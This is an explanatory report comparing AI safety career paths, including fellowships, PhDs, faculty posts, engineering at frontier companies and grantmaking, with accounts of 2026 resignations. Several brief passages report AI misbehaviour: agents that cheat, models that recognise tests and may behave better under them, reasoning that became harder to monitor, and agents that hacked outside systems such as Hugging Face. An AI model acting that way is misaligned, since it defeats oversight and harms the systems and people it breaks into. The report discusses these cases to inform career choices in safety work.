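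*Why AI safety researchers should consider a contract* recommends working temporarily as a research manager, but concedes that managers make no progress on their own research and can find the work emotionally tiring. It cites Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS, as saying that a lack of research managers is holding the field back. MATS employs many research managers, so Kidd knows the market well but also benefits when more people apply.

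### Two career ladders

Kairos and Constellation describe a clear route for new researchers, from BlueDot's introductory courses to ARENA's technical training, then to a mentored project at SPAR, a fellowship at MATS, and junior and senior research jobs. Each step gives researchers something to show when they apply for the next, although most applicants to the competitive programmes are rejected.

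For generalists, the usual route in April 2026 was to run a good university group and hope that a field-building organisation noticed. Employers did not want to give untested people important operational jobs, and those people had nowhere to prove themselves. A few years earlier they might have started a project. That has probably become harder because the field now has more institutions to coordinate with, which puts off people without contacts or a reputation.

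The guide to generalist projects says that the field loses the most would-be generalists after they have learned about it but before they have enough work to show a fellowship. It suggests organising a university group, where one student may handle events, recruitment and strategy in the same week. This is easy enough for a student but much less practical for someone with a full-time job and a family.

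Several new routes into this work appeared within months. SPAR added projects for generalists, and Gen Stream set up a one-week programme in London for people at an earlier stage. MATS (2026) added a founding and field-building track to its autumn fellowship, which pays $5,000 a month and covers housing, meals and travel for ten weeks. Researchers still have more full-time fellowships, but the April description of a missing career ladder was already becoming out of date.

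The career path is also clearer after the first job than before it, at least at MATS. MATS advertises a *Senior Research Manager* post that begins with leading three or four research managers, and one former research manager became its chief of staff. Smaller employers can offer less room to advance. Kairos had three staff in January 2026, though it had grown to 12 by the time it announced its new funding.

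### The Generator Residency

Kairos and Constellation launched the Generator Residency to fill the gap. It ran in Berkeley from 15 June to 28 August 2026. Residents spent the first few weeks pitching projects and meeting people in the field, then carried out one project with a budget and an experienced mentor. They received $6,000 a month plus housing and travel. According to a reply under the announcement, there were about 1,500 applications. Only 27 people became residents, fewer than one applicant in 50, so this route into generalist work was harder to enter than MATS.

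*What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* describes the generalists' work in August. Matt Handzel was chief of staff at a new organisation, mostly writing job descriptions and approaching candidates. Joe Hajj had interviewed more than ten managers in AI safety and was testing a course for people who had become managers without training. Bryan Sukidi was building a directory that would let programmes share information about promising applicants, with consent. Seth Lifland and Jacob Brinton were organising a three-day workshop for experienced professionals considering the field, and Andrew Wei was working on recruitment and strategy at the model evaluator METR.

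Most of the residents were recruiting, training or matching other people. That fits the claim that the field lacks staff, but it also puts several steps between a resident's work and any reduction in risk. A directory, for example, helps only if it leads to a better hire and that person does something useful that would not have happened otherwise. Matthew Kenney's project was more direct, as he built tools for research on the welfare of AI models and tested whether models can accurately report decision rules they learned in training.

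The organisers hoped to place most job-seeking residents in full-time roles within 12 months of the programme's end, by August 2027. The August list describes summer projects, some of them at Kairos and Constellation themselves, and gives no count of permanent jobs.

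## The case for a PhD and a faculty post

MATS and similar fellowships train researchers for a few months. Adam Gleave, who runs the research non-profit FAR.AI, thinks learning to lead research takes about five years, and that a PhD is usually the best way to spend them. He sets out the argument with Ortega and McGowan in *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* (2024), a post that mainly gives his own opinions.

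Gleave's argument for a PhD is about research leads, whom he considers one of the field's main shortages. He says a PhD isn't the best preparation for most jobs in AI safety. He advises people who want to become very good at running experiments to join a strong team as engineers, and he sees limited use for a PhD in communications, project management, field-building or operations. His argument also assumes the field needs new research agendas. If existing approaches are nearly good enough, he concedes, the most valuable work may be carrying them out.

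### How a PhD teaches judgement

According to Gleave, research leads stand out because they can generate ideas and pick the ones worth pursuing. People learn this by working on many projects and seeing which fail, but testing a single idea can take six months, so a student who learned only this way would get feedback on about ten ideas in five years. An experienced mentor can often say at once whether an idea is promising and why, so a student who pitched one every week would get feedback on more than 200 in the same period.

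A mentor's verdicts are only predictions, and a mentor with poor judgement will pass that on to students. Gleave therefore wants students to learn how a range of good researchers think, including other professors and senior students, until they can disagree with their own supervisor for good reasons. This makes the choice of university very important. He says professors in top departments have at least ten years of research experience and are comparable to senior team leads at the best companies.

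A PhD also offers freedom. Students can usually count on three to five years of funding, and a hands-off supervisor will let them work on almost anything. Gleave thinks this is long enough to try at least two ambitious agendas, so one can fail, but admits that many students waste the freedom on low-risk, incremental work. Supervisors have a reason to help, because their students' success reflects well on them. Students also learn to write for machine-learning researchers outside AI safety.

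He also concedes that a PhD does very little to teach students whether a result would matter for safety. He suggests they make up for this by attending safety conferences, doing internships and working alongside safety researchers. This is a large concession, because a research lead who picks projects that succeed but don't matter has not reduced any risk.

### Independent research and engineering jobs as training

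Independent researchers avoid the bad incentives of universities and companies, but they usually work alone. Gleave thinks most people need at least an hour with a mentor every other week, and few good mentors will give that much time to someone outside their organisation. Working alone is less of a problem in fields where experiments quickly show whether an idea is good, such as some interpretability research. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*, a late-2024 post by someone who had worked on technical AI safety for about a year before applying, says a PhD offers roughly the same freedom as independent research with much more stable funding.

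Engineers learn to carry out research faster than PhD students do, and Gleave suggests some future research leads should spend a year or two as engineers first. He doubts that the job alone will teach them to set a research agenda. Managers at AI companies often choose the research questions, and safety non-profits often hire people to work on an existing agenda, under colleagues who may be too junior to mentor them well. He says most research leads at AI companies seem to have PhDs. This is weak evidence that a PhD teaches people to lead research, because it may only reflect whom the companies used to hire.

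Some commenters on Gleave's post expected companies to train researchers better than he does. One offered to bet that companies would train many more alignment researchers than universities. An OpenAI employee without an undergraduate degree described getting direct mentoring from a manager, seeking advice from many other researchers and spending a lot of time on self-chosen research, but warned that this case was unusual. Another commenter, who knew people at Google DeepMind, doubted that its structure and incentives suited training researchers from scratch. Gleave and the commenter who offered the bet could both be right, because the bet was about alignment researchers in general and Gleave's claim is about the few who set agendas.

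Gleave advises comparing actual offers, because the best option on one path is usually far better than a typical option on another. He thinks an engineering job at a top safety non-profit probably beats a PhD at a low-ranked university where nobody works on safety.

### Supervision and credentials

One commenter said Gleave and colleagues had missed the most important objection, that many PhDs teach bad research methods and unclear writing, and sometimes reward fraud. The commenter thought almost any other job would be better preparation than working for a supervisor who lacked integrity. Gleave agreed that students should avoid such supervisors and ask a lab's current members hard questions before joining. But he thought that even without an excellent supervisor, a PhD teaches basic habits such as comparing a method with a simple baseline, repeating an experiment with different random seeds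 and reporting uncertainty. He often finds these missing from safety research by people with neither a PhD nor close mentoring.

Gleave had also seen plenty of students with flawed supervisors become good researchers, though he acknowledged that universities may have admitted people who would have done well anywhere.

A commenter with a PhD in cognitive psychology and neuroscience estimated that students spend less than 1% of their time developing and evaluating research programmes, the skill Gleave most wants them to learn. This is one person's guess about another discipline, but if it were typical of machine learning, it would weaken his case more than the existence of some bad supervisors does.

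*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* is by someone who started a technical AI safety PhD in Germany and quit. The writer says that students often work alone for months, meeting perhaps once a week with a supervisor who may not be an expert on their topic. Weekly meetings are more frequent than Gleave's minimum, and MATS fellows don't normally see their mentors more than once a week, so the more serious complaints are the supervisor's lack of expertise and the absence of a team. The writer thinks companies and non-profits usually do better on both, but says a great mentor matters most, which is close to Gleave's view.

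The same post argues that credentials matter little in machine learning and AI safety. Its examples are the leaders of the interpretability teams at Google and Anthropic, neither of whom has a graduate degree. These two prominent cases show that people can lead research without a PhD, but not how often it happens. The writer makes exceptions for professors, who need the degree, and for governance work, where it can add credibility. *You should consider applying to PhDs* says that government agencies in particular rely on degrees when they cannot judge technical ability themselves.

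Gleave recommends the PhD for its training, so the argument about credentials mostly doesn't apply to his case. The two sides disagree less about training than their titles suggest. The first good reason *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* gives for doing one is that students can try out their own ideas, watch them fail and slowly develop research judgement.

### Wellbeing, quitting and getting in

*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* says that PhD students tend to be unhappy and that studies support this, but gives no figures. Gleave accepts that many students have mental health problems and often get little support. His impression is that independent researchers and staff at some alignment non-profits may be doing just as badly. He enjoyed his own PhD and thinks much of the strain comes from open-ended research, wherever people do it. One commenter had decided to look for another route because they wanted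 to avoid depression.

High rates of depression among PhD students would not settle this disagreement without a fair comparison to similar people doing equally open-ended research elsewhere, which neither side offers. Until someone makes that comparison, PhD students' distress is a good reason to choose a supervisor carefully, but a weaker reason to expect independent research to be easier.

*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* says PhDs take three to seven years, depending on the country. Neither that post nor Gleave's gives a completion rate, and the usual rate would be a poor guide because it counts a student who leaves for a good safety job as a failure. The writer who quit had decided before starting to reassess the PhD later, and thinks many more students should leave. Planning to reassess also makes the choice less daunting for someone who doubts there is time for a full PhD. *You should consider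 applying to PhDs* recommends applying partly because students can leave if something better comes up, though it warns that leaving may upset the supervisor and hurt the safety community.

Applying costs about $80 per university and takes a few days to a few weeks. Many American deadlines fall in December for a start the following autumn. The best machine-learning programmes are very competitive. One commenter put the acceptance rate at about 10% for Britain's Centres for Doctoral Training, which train PhD students in groups. MATS is even harder to get into, although different people apply to each.

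*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* makes an argument for the PhD that Gleave overlooks. A student who cares about safety may take a place that would otherwise have gone to someone with no interest in it, whereas a safety organisation that didn't hire the student would hire someone else who cares about safety. This adds a safety researcher only if the student goes on to work on safety, which a supervisor with a grant for another project may not allow.

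### What a professor gains and gives up

Professors normally need a PhD. *You should consider applying to PhDs* suggests that more people should aim to set up safety labs at prestigious universities. Professors can choose their group's research questions, recruit students who will stay for several years, and speak to journalists and officials with a title they recognise. Tenure makes professors hard to dismiss, so they can more safely spend years on a question of no commercial value or criticise a powerful company. Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, warns that society could lose the expertise it needs to govern AI as AI companies draw away professors and students.

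Training students may be the strongest reason to take a faculty post. In the 2023 question session, Open Philanthropy staff said that AI safety had a greater shortage of people who could mentor junior researchers than of strong researchers in general. There are also plenty of people to teach. Zucker's *AI Talent Frenzy Complicates How Universities Retain, Recruit Doctoral Students* reports that Naomi Saphra was inundated with emails from would-be PhD students before she had started as an assistant professor at Boston University.

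Most of these students will not stay in universities. Stanford's AI Index found that in 2011 roughly 41% of new AI PhDs went to companies and about the same share went into academia. By 2022 the shares were 70.7% and 20%, as reported by the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 in *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026). *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) also puts the share going straight into industry at 70%. A professor who teaches students to take safety seriously could therefore influence companies without working for one, but only if the students act on what they learned after they join.

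One drawback of this path is how long it takes. Cotra estimates that seven years of success in academia would have taken her only to the start of an assistant professorship. In the United States, a tenure decision usually comes about six years after that job begins, so the whole route can take 12 years or more. Candidates compete for a small number of posts at each stage and may have to move to another city or country to get one. Professors also spend much of their week teaching, sitting on committees and raising money.

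### Who pays for the research group

Universities usually pay professors' salaries but not the other costs of a research group. According to Open Philanthropy staff, a professor has to find money for each new student. Grants from bodies such as the US National Science Foundation often cover only students, so a professor may struggle to pay for the computing, engineers or data labelling that a student's experiment needs. Funders such as Coefficient Giving can cover these costs, so a grantmaker's decision may determine how large a safety group grows and what it can try.

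Professors can choose their own questions, but they have to persuade somebody to pay for the students and equipment. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* says that this pushes academics towards fashionable topics and publishable papers.

Even a well-funded group has far less computing power than an AI company. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the US government gave $1.5 billion to non-defence academic AI research in 2021, and that Google spent the same amount on DeepMind alone. Companies produced 90% of notable AI models in 2024. In 2025, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together spent $380 billion on AI, according to Schneier on Security's *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* (2026), although most spending on that scale goes on data centres and other infrastructure, not research.

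How much a shortage of computing power matters depends on the research question. When a reader of *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* asked about it, the writer called it a "medium-sized deal". Academics can test an idea on a small model and hope that someone with a larger budget takes it up. They can also do good work on interpretability, benchmarks, theory and attempts to break a model's safeguards, and running an existing frontier model costs much less than training one. But the writer still regularly gave up on ideas for lack of computing power.

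Open Philanthropy staff similarly thought in 2023 that researchers could do a lot of interpretability work on very small models, but that scalable oversight, which means supervising AI on tasks people find hard to check, was difficult to study without capable models. They admitted that academic projects often have no effect on companies because the researchers did not plan for practical constraints.

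Open Philanthropy admitted that projects had been wasted, but thought many people in its community wrongly treated the influence of research outside AI companies as zero. Companies can easily adopt a benchmark, and evidence of dangerous behaviour can influence policy even if no company changes its methods. Researchers can also bring their ideas into AI companies by joining them, as Ethan Perez and Collin Burns did. Open Philanthropy was funding this research, so it had a stake in defending it, but its admission about wasted projects makes the defence more believable.

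### Dragan, Bengio and others

Anca Dragan, a computer science professor at the University of California, Berkeley, is one of the best-known safety researchers to have joined a company. According to 爱范儿, she said when she went to Google DeepMind that she needed the data, computing power and budget that frontier safety research requires. This fits the limits described above and applies most to people who want to study the largest models. A theorist or someone who builds benchmarks would gain less from the same move.

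Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist who stayed at Berkeley, gave a similar explanation for why so few people return. He told The Information, in an interview relayed by 张 in *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, that anyone with access to industry's resources would find it very hard to go back to working with poorly equipped students. Ideally, professors would spend time in industry and bring what they learned back to the classroom, but Gonzalez expected most colleagues on leave at AI companies to stay there.

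Ben Levinstein's career followed that pattern. He was an associate professor of philosophy at the University of Illinois, took leave to work at Anthropic, and then decided to leave Illinois in autumn 2026 and stay at the company (Leiter Reports, *Levinstein from Illinois/Urbana to Anthropic (!)*, 2026). Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, received the most prestigious award in mathematics and minutes later announced that he was joining OpenAI's safety division (Tiku, *Why tech companies are poaching top economists*, 2026).

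Fortune (2025) reported that before ChatGPT, many top AI companies let established academics keep a part-time university post, where they could continue teaching and training students. Professors disagreed about whether this arrangement had become rarer. One at New York University said it had, because companies were offering millions of dollars for a full-time commitment.

In October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, addressed an open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, to the researchers he had trained and those who had trained on his work. He wrote that he had long played down colleagues' warnings because he could not face the possibility that his life's work might do harm. He changed his mind after the release of ChatGPT.

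By training students, Bengio gained an audience inside the companies he now criticises, which supports the case for academia. His career also weakens that case, because his years in academia did not protect him from what he calls "motivated reasoning". A professor who has spent decades on a line of research can find its dangers as hard to admit as a company employee does.

### How many academics move to companies

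*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) has the best data on moves from academia to industry. It links the publications of 42,000 AI researchers in the United States to government employment records. The share of these researchers working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. Most academics stayed where they were in a typical year, but the proportion moving to industry rose from about 2.2% a year around 2010 to 3.4% by 2021, and from 4.4% to 6.6% among those under 40. About 70% of those who moved were still in industry five years later.

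These figures count PhD students with university jobs as academics, so they do not measure resignations by professors. A student who publishes a paper, graduates and joins Google can appear as someone leaving academia, which probably explains part of the higher rate among younger people. The data also stop in 2021, before ChatGPT, and cover AI researchers of every kind, most of whom do not work on safety.

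Counts of professors are less complete. Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin found that 211 AI faculty members left North American universities between 2004 and 2018, 149 for industry jobs and 62 to found start-ups, according to the Linux Foundation's *From Campus to Community Part Two*. That is about 14 a year. By July 2026 The Atlantic had counted at least 80 current or former professors at four leading AI companies, 爱范儿 reported. The second count covers people from any discipline who joined in any year, so comparing the two numbers would not show how fast departures grew. Gonzalez said that departures rose sharply in 2026. 张 names several professors who left that year, including Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford and Bo Li of Illinois, who both joined Meta in July.

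Moving to industry changes what researchers produce. Akcigit and colleagues compared researchers who moved to industry with similar researchers who moved between universities, since people who change jobs differ from those who stay. Those who went to industry published 65% fewer papers a year than the comparison group would suggest, while their patents rose more than sixfold and their pay rose by 63%. The study cannot show whether their unpublished work did more or less good than the missing papers would have. But publishing less is a drawback for a safety researcher who wants other people to check and build on the work.

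The departures also affect prospective PhD students. A commenter on Gleave's post worried that the academics most willing to supervise AI safety students were leaving for industry, which would limit how many of these students universities could train. Gleave's case depends on finding a good supervisor who will still be there in a few years, so applicants should ask prospective supervisors whether they plan to take leave at a company. The shortage also makes the faculty path more valuable for anyone who would stay on it, because each departure makes the remaining professors harder to replace.

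## The case for engineering at an AI company

The models and computing power that draw professors to frontier AI companies are also a large part of the case for working there as an engineer. An engineer can study the strongest models before outsiders see them, and can change how those models behave for every user. But the engineer also helps the company build technology that many of its staff think could kill people on a vast scale. Several employees resigned over that danger in autumn 2026.

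### Research and implementation

In the last quarter of 2025, MATS Research, which runs the MATS fellowship, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the people they needed. The interviewees came from AI companies, other safety organisations, think tanks, funders and government bodies. MATS concluded that technical safety jobs at frontier AI companies fall into two separate tracks. Researchers test new ideas for making models safe, and implementation engineers build the successful ones into products.

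Suppose a researcher writes a program that reads an AI agent's reasoning and flags signs that the agent is about to cheat. The researcher can test the program on staged tasks and count how many cheats it catches. An implementation engineer then has to run it on customers' real work without slowing the product or interrupting agents that are doing nothing wrong. Other safeguards can make a model worse at following instructions, writing code or getting facts right. According to MATS, nobody can study these trade-offs outside a frontier company.

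Outsiders rarely go straight into implementation. The work requires senior software skills, which usually take years in industry to build, and companies rely heavily on existing employees who know their internal systems and standards. A three-month research fellowship gives little practice in navigating a huge codebase or coordinating a change across several teams. Interviewees suggested that fellowships should let people work together on large shared codebases.

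The research track is more open to outsiders, especially those who have tested language models or are strongly committed to safety. But employers across the field told MATS that they have too few senior people to supervise beginners. They therefore prefer candidates who need little supervision, and they give more weight to a recommendation from a respected colleague who has worked with the candidate than to degrees, interviews or even publications.

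The study has clear limits. One person, John Teichman, conducted and analysed all the interviews and wrote the report, which gives general impressions instead of counts. It does not give the number of interviewees who worked at frontier companies. MATS chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field, and because it runs a fellowship, it benefits from the finding that fellowships play a crucial role in hiring. The finding about implementation is more believable because it goes against MATS's interests, since the companies seldom hire people like its fellows for those jobs.

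For an engineer outside the companies, the most realistic way into implementation may be to take an ordinary engineering job at one and transfer later. That could mean spending the first year or two making models more capable, the work that the companies' critics object to most.

### What the path offers

Some safety work depends on what only a company's staff can see. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, describes what they did at OpenAI before it fired them in autumn 2026. Tomek Korbak tried to find out why the written reasoning of the company's Astra-class models had become harder to monitor. He was also the technical contact for METR when it investigated how OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Jasmine Wang helped lead a programme on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. An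 academic could work on the general theory behind any of these, but would have struggled to do the work itself without OpenAI's unreleased models and internal records.

Feedback also tends to come faster than in academic research, where Gleave estimated that testing one idea can take six months. An engineer who changes a working product can measure what happened and try again. This is a good way to learn engineering, but it is less useful for finding out whether a safeguard would hold against a much more capable model. Jacob Coxon, who trained models at OpenAI and Anthropic, told Mills (2026) in *Scoop* that it is now "just a daily fact" of the work that models recognise when they are being tested. Such models may behave better in tests than in real use, so a quick, encouraging result can mislead.

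Experienced colleagues are another attraction. Being managed by a senior researcher is an opportunity that is hard to find elsewhere, if people who can supervise others are as scarce as MATS's interviewees say. The pay is also high, and staff can use it to support safety work, although much of it is in company shares.

The largest claimed benefit is influence over systems people use. A professor can publish a safeguard and hope that a company adopts it, whereas an engineer who builds it into a popular model protects every user at once. The engineer's counterfactual impact is smaller than this suggests, because companies have commercial reasons to prevent obvious harms and a colleague might have built the same safeguard a few months later. An engineer probably makes more difference by pushing for work that the company would otherwise skip.

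In the early 2020s, people hiring for safety teams often argued that AI safety had plenty of ideas to test and too few engineers to test them. They thought a good software engineer could start contributing with little background in machine learning. Some of that demand remains. MATS found a strong preference for "iterators", its term for researchers who can quickly run experiments on questions someone else has set. But its interviewees mainly described a shortage of senior people, and extra money does not help a team hire juniors if nobody has time to manage them. AI agents have also begun to take over some of the coding that juniors used to do. The old argument still applies to experienced engineers with good judgement, but it is now poor advice for most new graduates.

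### Why Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic

In November 2025, after nearly seven years of researching AI risk, Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic to help design the character of its AI model, Claude, and the written specification of how Claude should behave. Before he started, he publicly explained his reasons for joining and the main objections. The job was not in engineering, so his reasons offer little insight into what engineers do, but they bear directly on whether someone worried about AI should join a frontier company at all.

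Carlsmith thought the job might be the best way for him to help, though he was not confident. He expected the behaviour of AI models to matter more as they gained influence in society, and thought his background suited the work. He had also written about AI companies from a distance for years and wanted to see how they worked. He expected to learn a great deal even if he later left.

He admitted there was a good argument against the work itself. An AI that tried to take over the world would most likely be violating its specification, and a better specification does not help if the model doesn't follow it. He gave this argument some weight but decided the work was still worth trying.

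Carlsmith's best guess was that Anthropic does more good than harm, though some people think nobody should work there because it makes competition between AI companies fiercer and brings dangerous systems closer. The company can publish safety research on the strongest models, show the public how those models misbehave and set an example for other companies. Carlsmith felt worse about the industry when he imagined it without Anthropic. He conceded that this thought experiment could mislead, because Anthropic's staff would be doing something else in that world, and some of it might be more useful. He also distrusted any argument that relied on the company doing the right thing when that would cripple its business.

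His second answer was that Anthropic's overall effect on the world did not settle whether he should work there, because he knew people whose safety work seemed valuable to him even though their employers were probably doing harm. This argument is reasonable for someone whose own work clearly promotes safety, but much weaker for an engineer whose work makes the next model more powerful.

A related objection is that people who want to slow AI down should work outside the companies, which have strong reasons to resist. Carlsmith strongly supports slowing down, but thinks the world also needs to learn how to make AI safe, partly because a slowdown is meant to allow time for that. He adds that companies can help bring about a slowdown, for example by sharing credible evidence of danger.

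Carlsmith had little to say against the concern that Anthropic already employs too many of the people who work on AI safety. Concentrating them in one company can make them think alike and reluctant to criticise it, and leaves other organisations short of talent. He accepted that he was adding to the problem, but argued that this particular job was much better for him at Anthropic than elsewhere, and that having many safety-minded colleagues had some benefits.

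He took the risk to his public writing more seriously and negotiated terms before he joined. Anthropic would have to approve anything he published about his work there. He could write freely about other subjects, including AI, if he made clear that he was not speaking for the company. He said he would see it as a strong reason to leave if he could not do roughly the public writing he wanted. A junior engineer may not be in as good a position as a well-known writer to ask for such terms.

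Working at a company can also change what a person believes. Carlsmith had published many of his main views before joining and planned to keep talking to people who disagreed with Anthropic. He would not promise to resist every change of mind, because some of what he learned there might be true. That is fair, but he would still have to judge for himself whether evidence or his colleagues had persuaded him.

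Owning shares in the company creates another pressure, since a decision to put safety first could cost employees a lot of money. A reader asked why Carlsmith would accept equity when his work could affect how safe the company's models were. He replied that the conflict of interest was real, but the shares could be worth too much to give up lightly. He wanted some of the money for donations, and some for security, freedom and his family. He planned to accept the shares for now and reconsider as he learned more. An Anthropic employee thought that friendships and a stable, high-status job distorted their judgement far more than shares did. Another reader pointed out that people do not notice everything that influences them.

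The last objection was that his move would make people trust Anthropic more than they should. Carlsmith tried to prevent this by writing openly that he put the chance that the technology would destroy humanity's future at 10% or more. He also said that neither Anthropic nor anyone else had an adequate plan for building superintelligence (AI much more capable than any human), and that a wiser world would not let any company try. Most employees will never publish such views, so outsiders may well read their choice of employer as approval.

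Carlsmith wrote all of this before his first day, so it explains well why someone might join but can't show how the job turned out. He also left open when a safety-minded employee should give up on the company. He thought Anthropic might one day have to drop out of the race, and wished he were more confident that it would. Holden Karnofsky, who once ran Open Philanthropy's AI work and has since joined Anthropic, was asked at what level of capability he would stop, and said he could not name one. Unless there were clear signs that the AI meant harm, he would want to know whether a pause would persuade anyone else to stop too. Someone who joins planning to leave if things get too dangerous may therefore never see an obvious moment to go.

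### The call to leave

In an open letter of October 2026, Yoshua Bengio asks people who put safety first to leave frontier companies. He accepts that staff have far more information and resources than the public, and says he is not judging those who stay. He argues that safety teams are not slowing the race enough, in part because their work sometimes conflicts with the company's main goal of releasing the next model. He rejects the usual defence that a Chinese or less responsible American company would otherwise build advanced AI first, because he thinks no company or country is ready to build it safely. He also doubts that governments will regulate in time.

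If he is right, skilled people inside AI companies are putting their talent and reputation behind projects they cannot steer. He wants them to join organisations with no shareholders, such as LawZero, a non-profit he founded to build AI that is safe by design. The governments of Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work, and he says it now needs time and people. The letter is therefore partly meant to recruit staff, much like the posts that advertise grantmaking jobs.

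Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic a month earlier. In his statement of 8 September, reproduced in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026), he said of OpenAI and Anthropic that "neither company is acting responsibly." He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not taken in what was at stake, while people at Anthropic understood it but believed they had to win the race because nobody else would behave responsibly. He thought American companies could agree to slow down, and that preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on making models more capable.

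Coxon was describing companies whose models he had helped make more powerful. He had spent three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He had been at Anthropic for only four months and told Mills that he had not seen it compromise safety to keep up with competitors. But he knew the incentives, and he feared that the pressure to race would eventually force it to cut corners. He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, although he still held shares in OpenAI.

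Neither company immediately responded to the Associated Press's request for comment for *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Anthropic had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension." Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that two senior safety researchers still working at Anthropic supported much of what Coxon said. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, wrote that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior."

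These posts are evidence for both sides. If the people in charge of the safety research think it is not on track, staying to do more of it looks less promising. But the posts also show that at least some senior employees at Anthropic can criticise the company's position in public and keep their jobs.

David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI is harder for the companies to dismiss because he had worked on the safeguards. In three and a half years there, he led the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He also led the drafting of the framework OpenAI uses to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release, 爱范儿 reported. His complaint was more about culture than rules. In an essay for The Atlantic, quoted in Constantin's *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026), he wrote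 that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" and that this no longer works now that mistakes can do much more damage. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power stations, where planning is slow and layers of backup prevent one person's error from causing a disaster.

Robinson described his former colleagues as clever, hard-working and trying to make good choices. He thought OpenAI was falling short even with such people on its staff, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to fix a company by joining it. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. These measures are useful, but they do not address his claim that the company moves from one launch to the next too quickly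 to be careful.

Some readers of Robinson's essay suggested that people who resign for reasons of conscience should disclose how much stock they own and have sold. This is a fair request, though wealth does not make a criticism false, and employees who defend their companies should disclose the same information.

Joe Benton's departure from Anthropic is the most relevant case for choosing between working inside and outside an AI company. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) says that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety. He doubts that governments will restrain the companies while the public cannot see what happens inside them, so he was moving to METR to show that independent checks are possible. He had an interest in promoting his new employer's work. His move also shows that time at a company can be good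 preparation for scrutinising the industry, which is an argument for joining one for a while.

### Speaking to outsiders

OpenAI's dismissal of Korbak, Wang and Balesni became public a day before Robinson's essay. A spokesperson said three employees had broken the company's policies on access to sensitive information and handled such information outside its established procedures. Korbak and colleagues replied that they had followed the working norms of the time, and denied being the source of a leak to the press. In a letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI, they said the way the company handled the dismissals had left former colleagues afraid to raise concerns and to work with outside experts as they used to.

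Joshua Achiam, who had left his post as OpenAI's chief futurist in July, argued that everything depended on the kind of information involved, which OpenAI had not disclosed. A company has good reason to fire someone who gives away technical secrets. Firing someone for sharing safety evidence that outside evaluators need would be much more worrying. Outsiders cannot yet tell which it was. Either way, an engineer who joins a company to share safety evidence depends on the company's view of what may be shared, which can change.

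### Whether staying changes anything

Carlsmith and Bengio largely agree about the danger but disagree about how much a safety-minded employee can do about it. The events of 2026 support each of them in part. In July more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed a letter calling for tools to slow the automated development of AI. According to Nolan, OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training, partly in response to concerns like theirs, while they investigated how their models had broken into outside systems. At the end of September OpenAI cancelled the launch of a new version of Astra because it had failed the company's own safety tests. Yet OpenAI had begun training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August, within weeks of the break-ins. Staff seem able to delay or stop a particular release, but there is less sign that they can change a company's direction.

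The choice also depends on who would take over the job. Benton says that many safety researchers at AI companies fear that less conscientious people would replace them. The MATS interviews partly support this fear for implementation jobs, because a company that fills them from its general engineering staff may well choose someone less interested in safety. When someone like Coxon leaves, the company loses a person who was making its models more powerful, but a rich company can usually hire another. Bengio addresses his appeal to people who put safety first, many of whom hold the jobs in which a careless successor could do the most harm.

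## How much influence one more grantmaker has

Someone deciding whether to join a funder has to ask who would do the job otherwise, as does an engineer deciding whether to leave an AI company. Sceptics say the best proposals are easy to recognise, so any competent grantmaker would fund them. An extra grantmaker would then change only the decisions on borderline projects, which may be little better than whatever else the money would have funded. If so, a person could hand out $30 million in a year and achieve little more than would have happened without them.

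This argument assumes that a similar person is available for the job and that the same proposals would arrive no matter who held it. Advocates of grantmaking dispute both assumptions.

### Who would take the job instead

When Coefficient Giving offered Jake Mendel his job, it told him that he was the only candidate left and that nobody else would get an offer if he declined. In *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving*, he wrote that if someone declined an offer in the late-2025 round, the team would probably make one fewer hire then too. His team wanted people who could succeed in research, and most of them preferred to stay in research. Some strong researchers who did apply lacked other skills the job needs.

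Staff described the same pattern in Open Philanthropy's 2023 question session. One said that without the top one to three candidates in earlier rounds, the team would often have hired nobody, and guessed that the hiring standard had been somewhat too high. Another, who had run about four rounds, thought each would have ended with no hires, or significantly fewer, without the top few applicants.

A funder that sets its hiring standard too high turns the runner-up away, which makes the successful candidate harder to replace. But if that candidate declines, the funder can search again the next year, so it may lose one year of someone's work rather than a whole career. Colleagues can also take on the most urgent grants in the meantime.

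Mendel also cites his team's growth as evidence. The team made $40 million of grants in 2024 and expected to make over $140 million in 2025, while its headcount tripled. Mendel says the team thought the spread of grant quality had stayed about the same, so excellent grants had increased along with borderline ones. If the extra staff had added only borderline grants, average quality should have fallen. But the team was judging its own grants, and its growth doesn't show that hiring caused the extra spending, since a funder that has decided to spend more will also hire more people.

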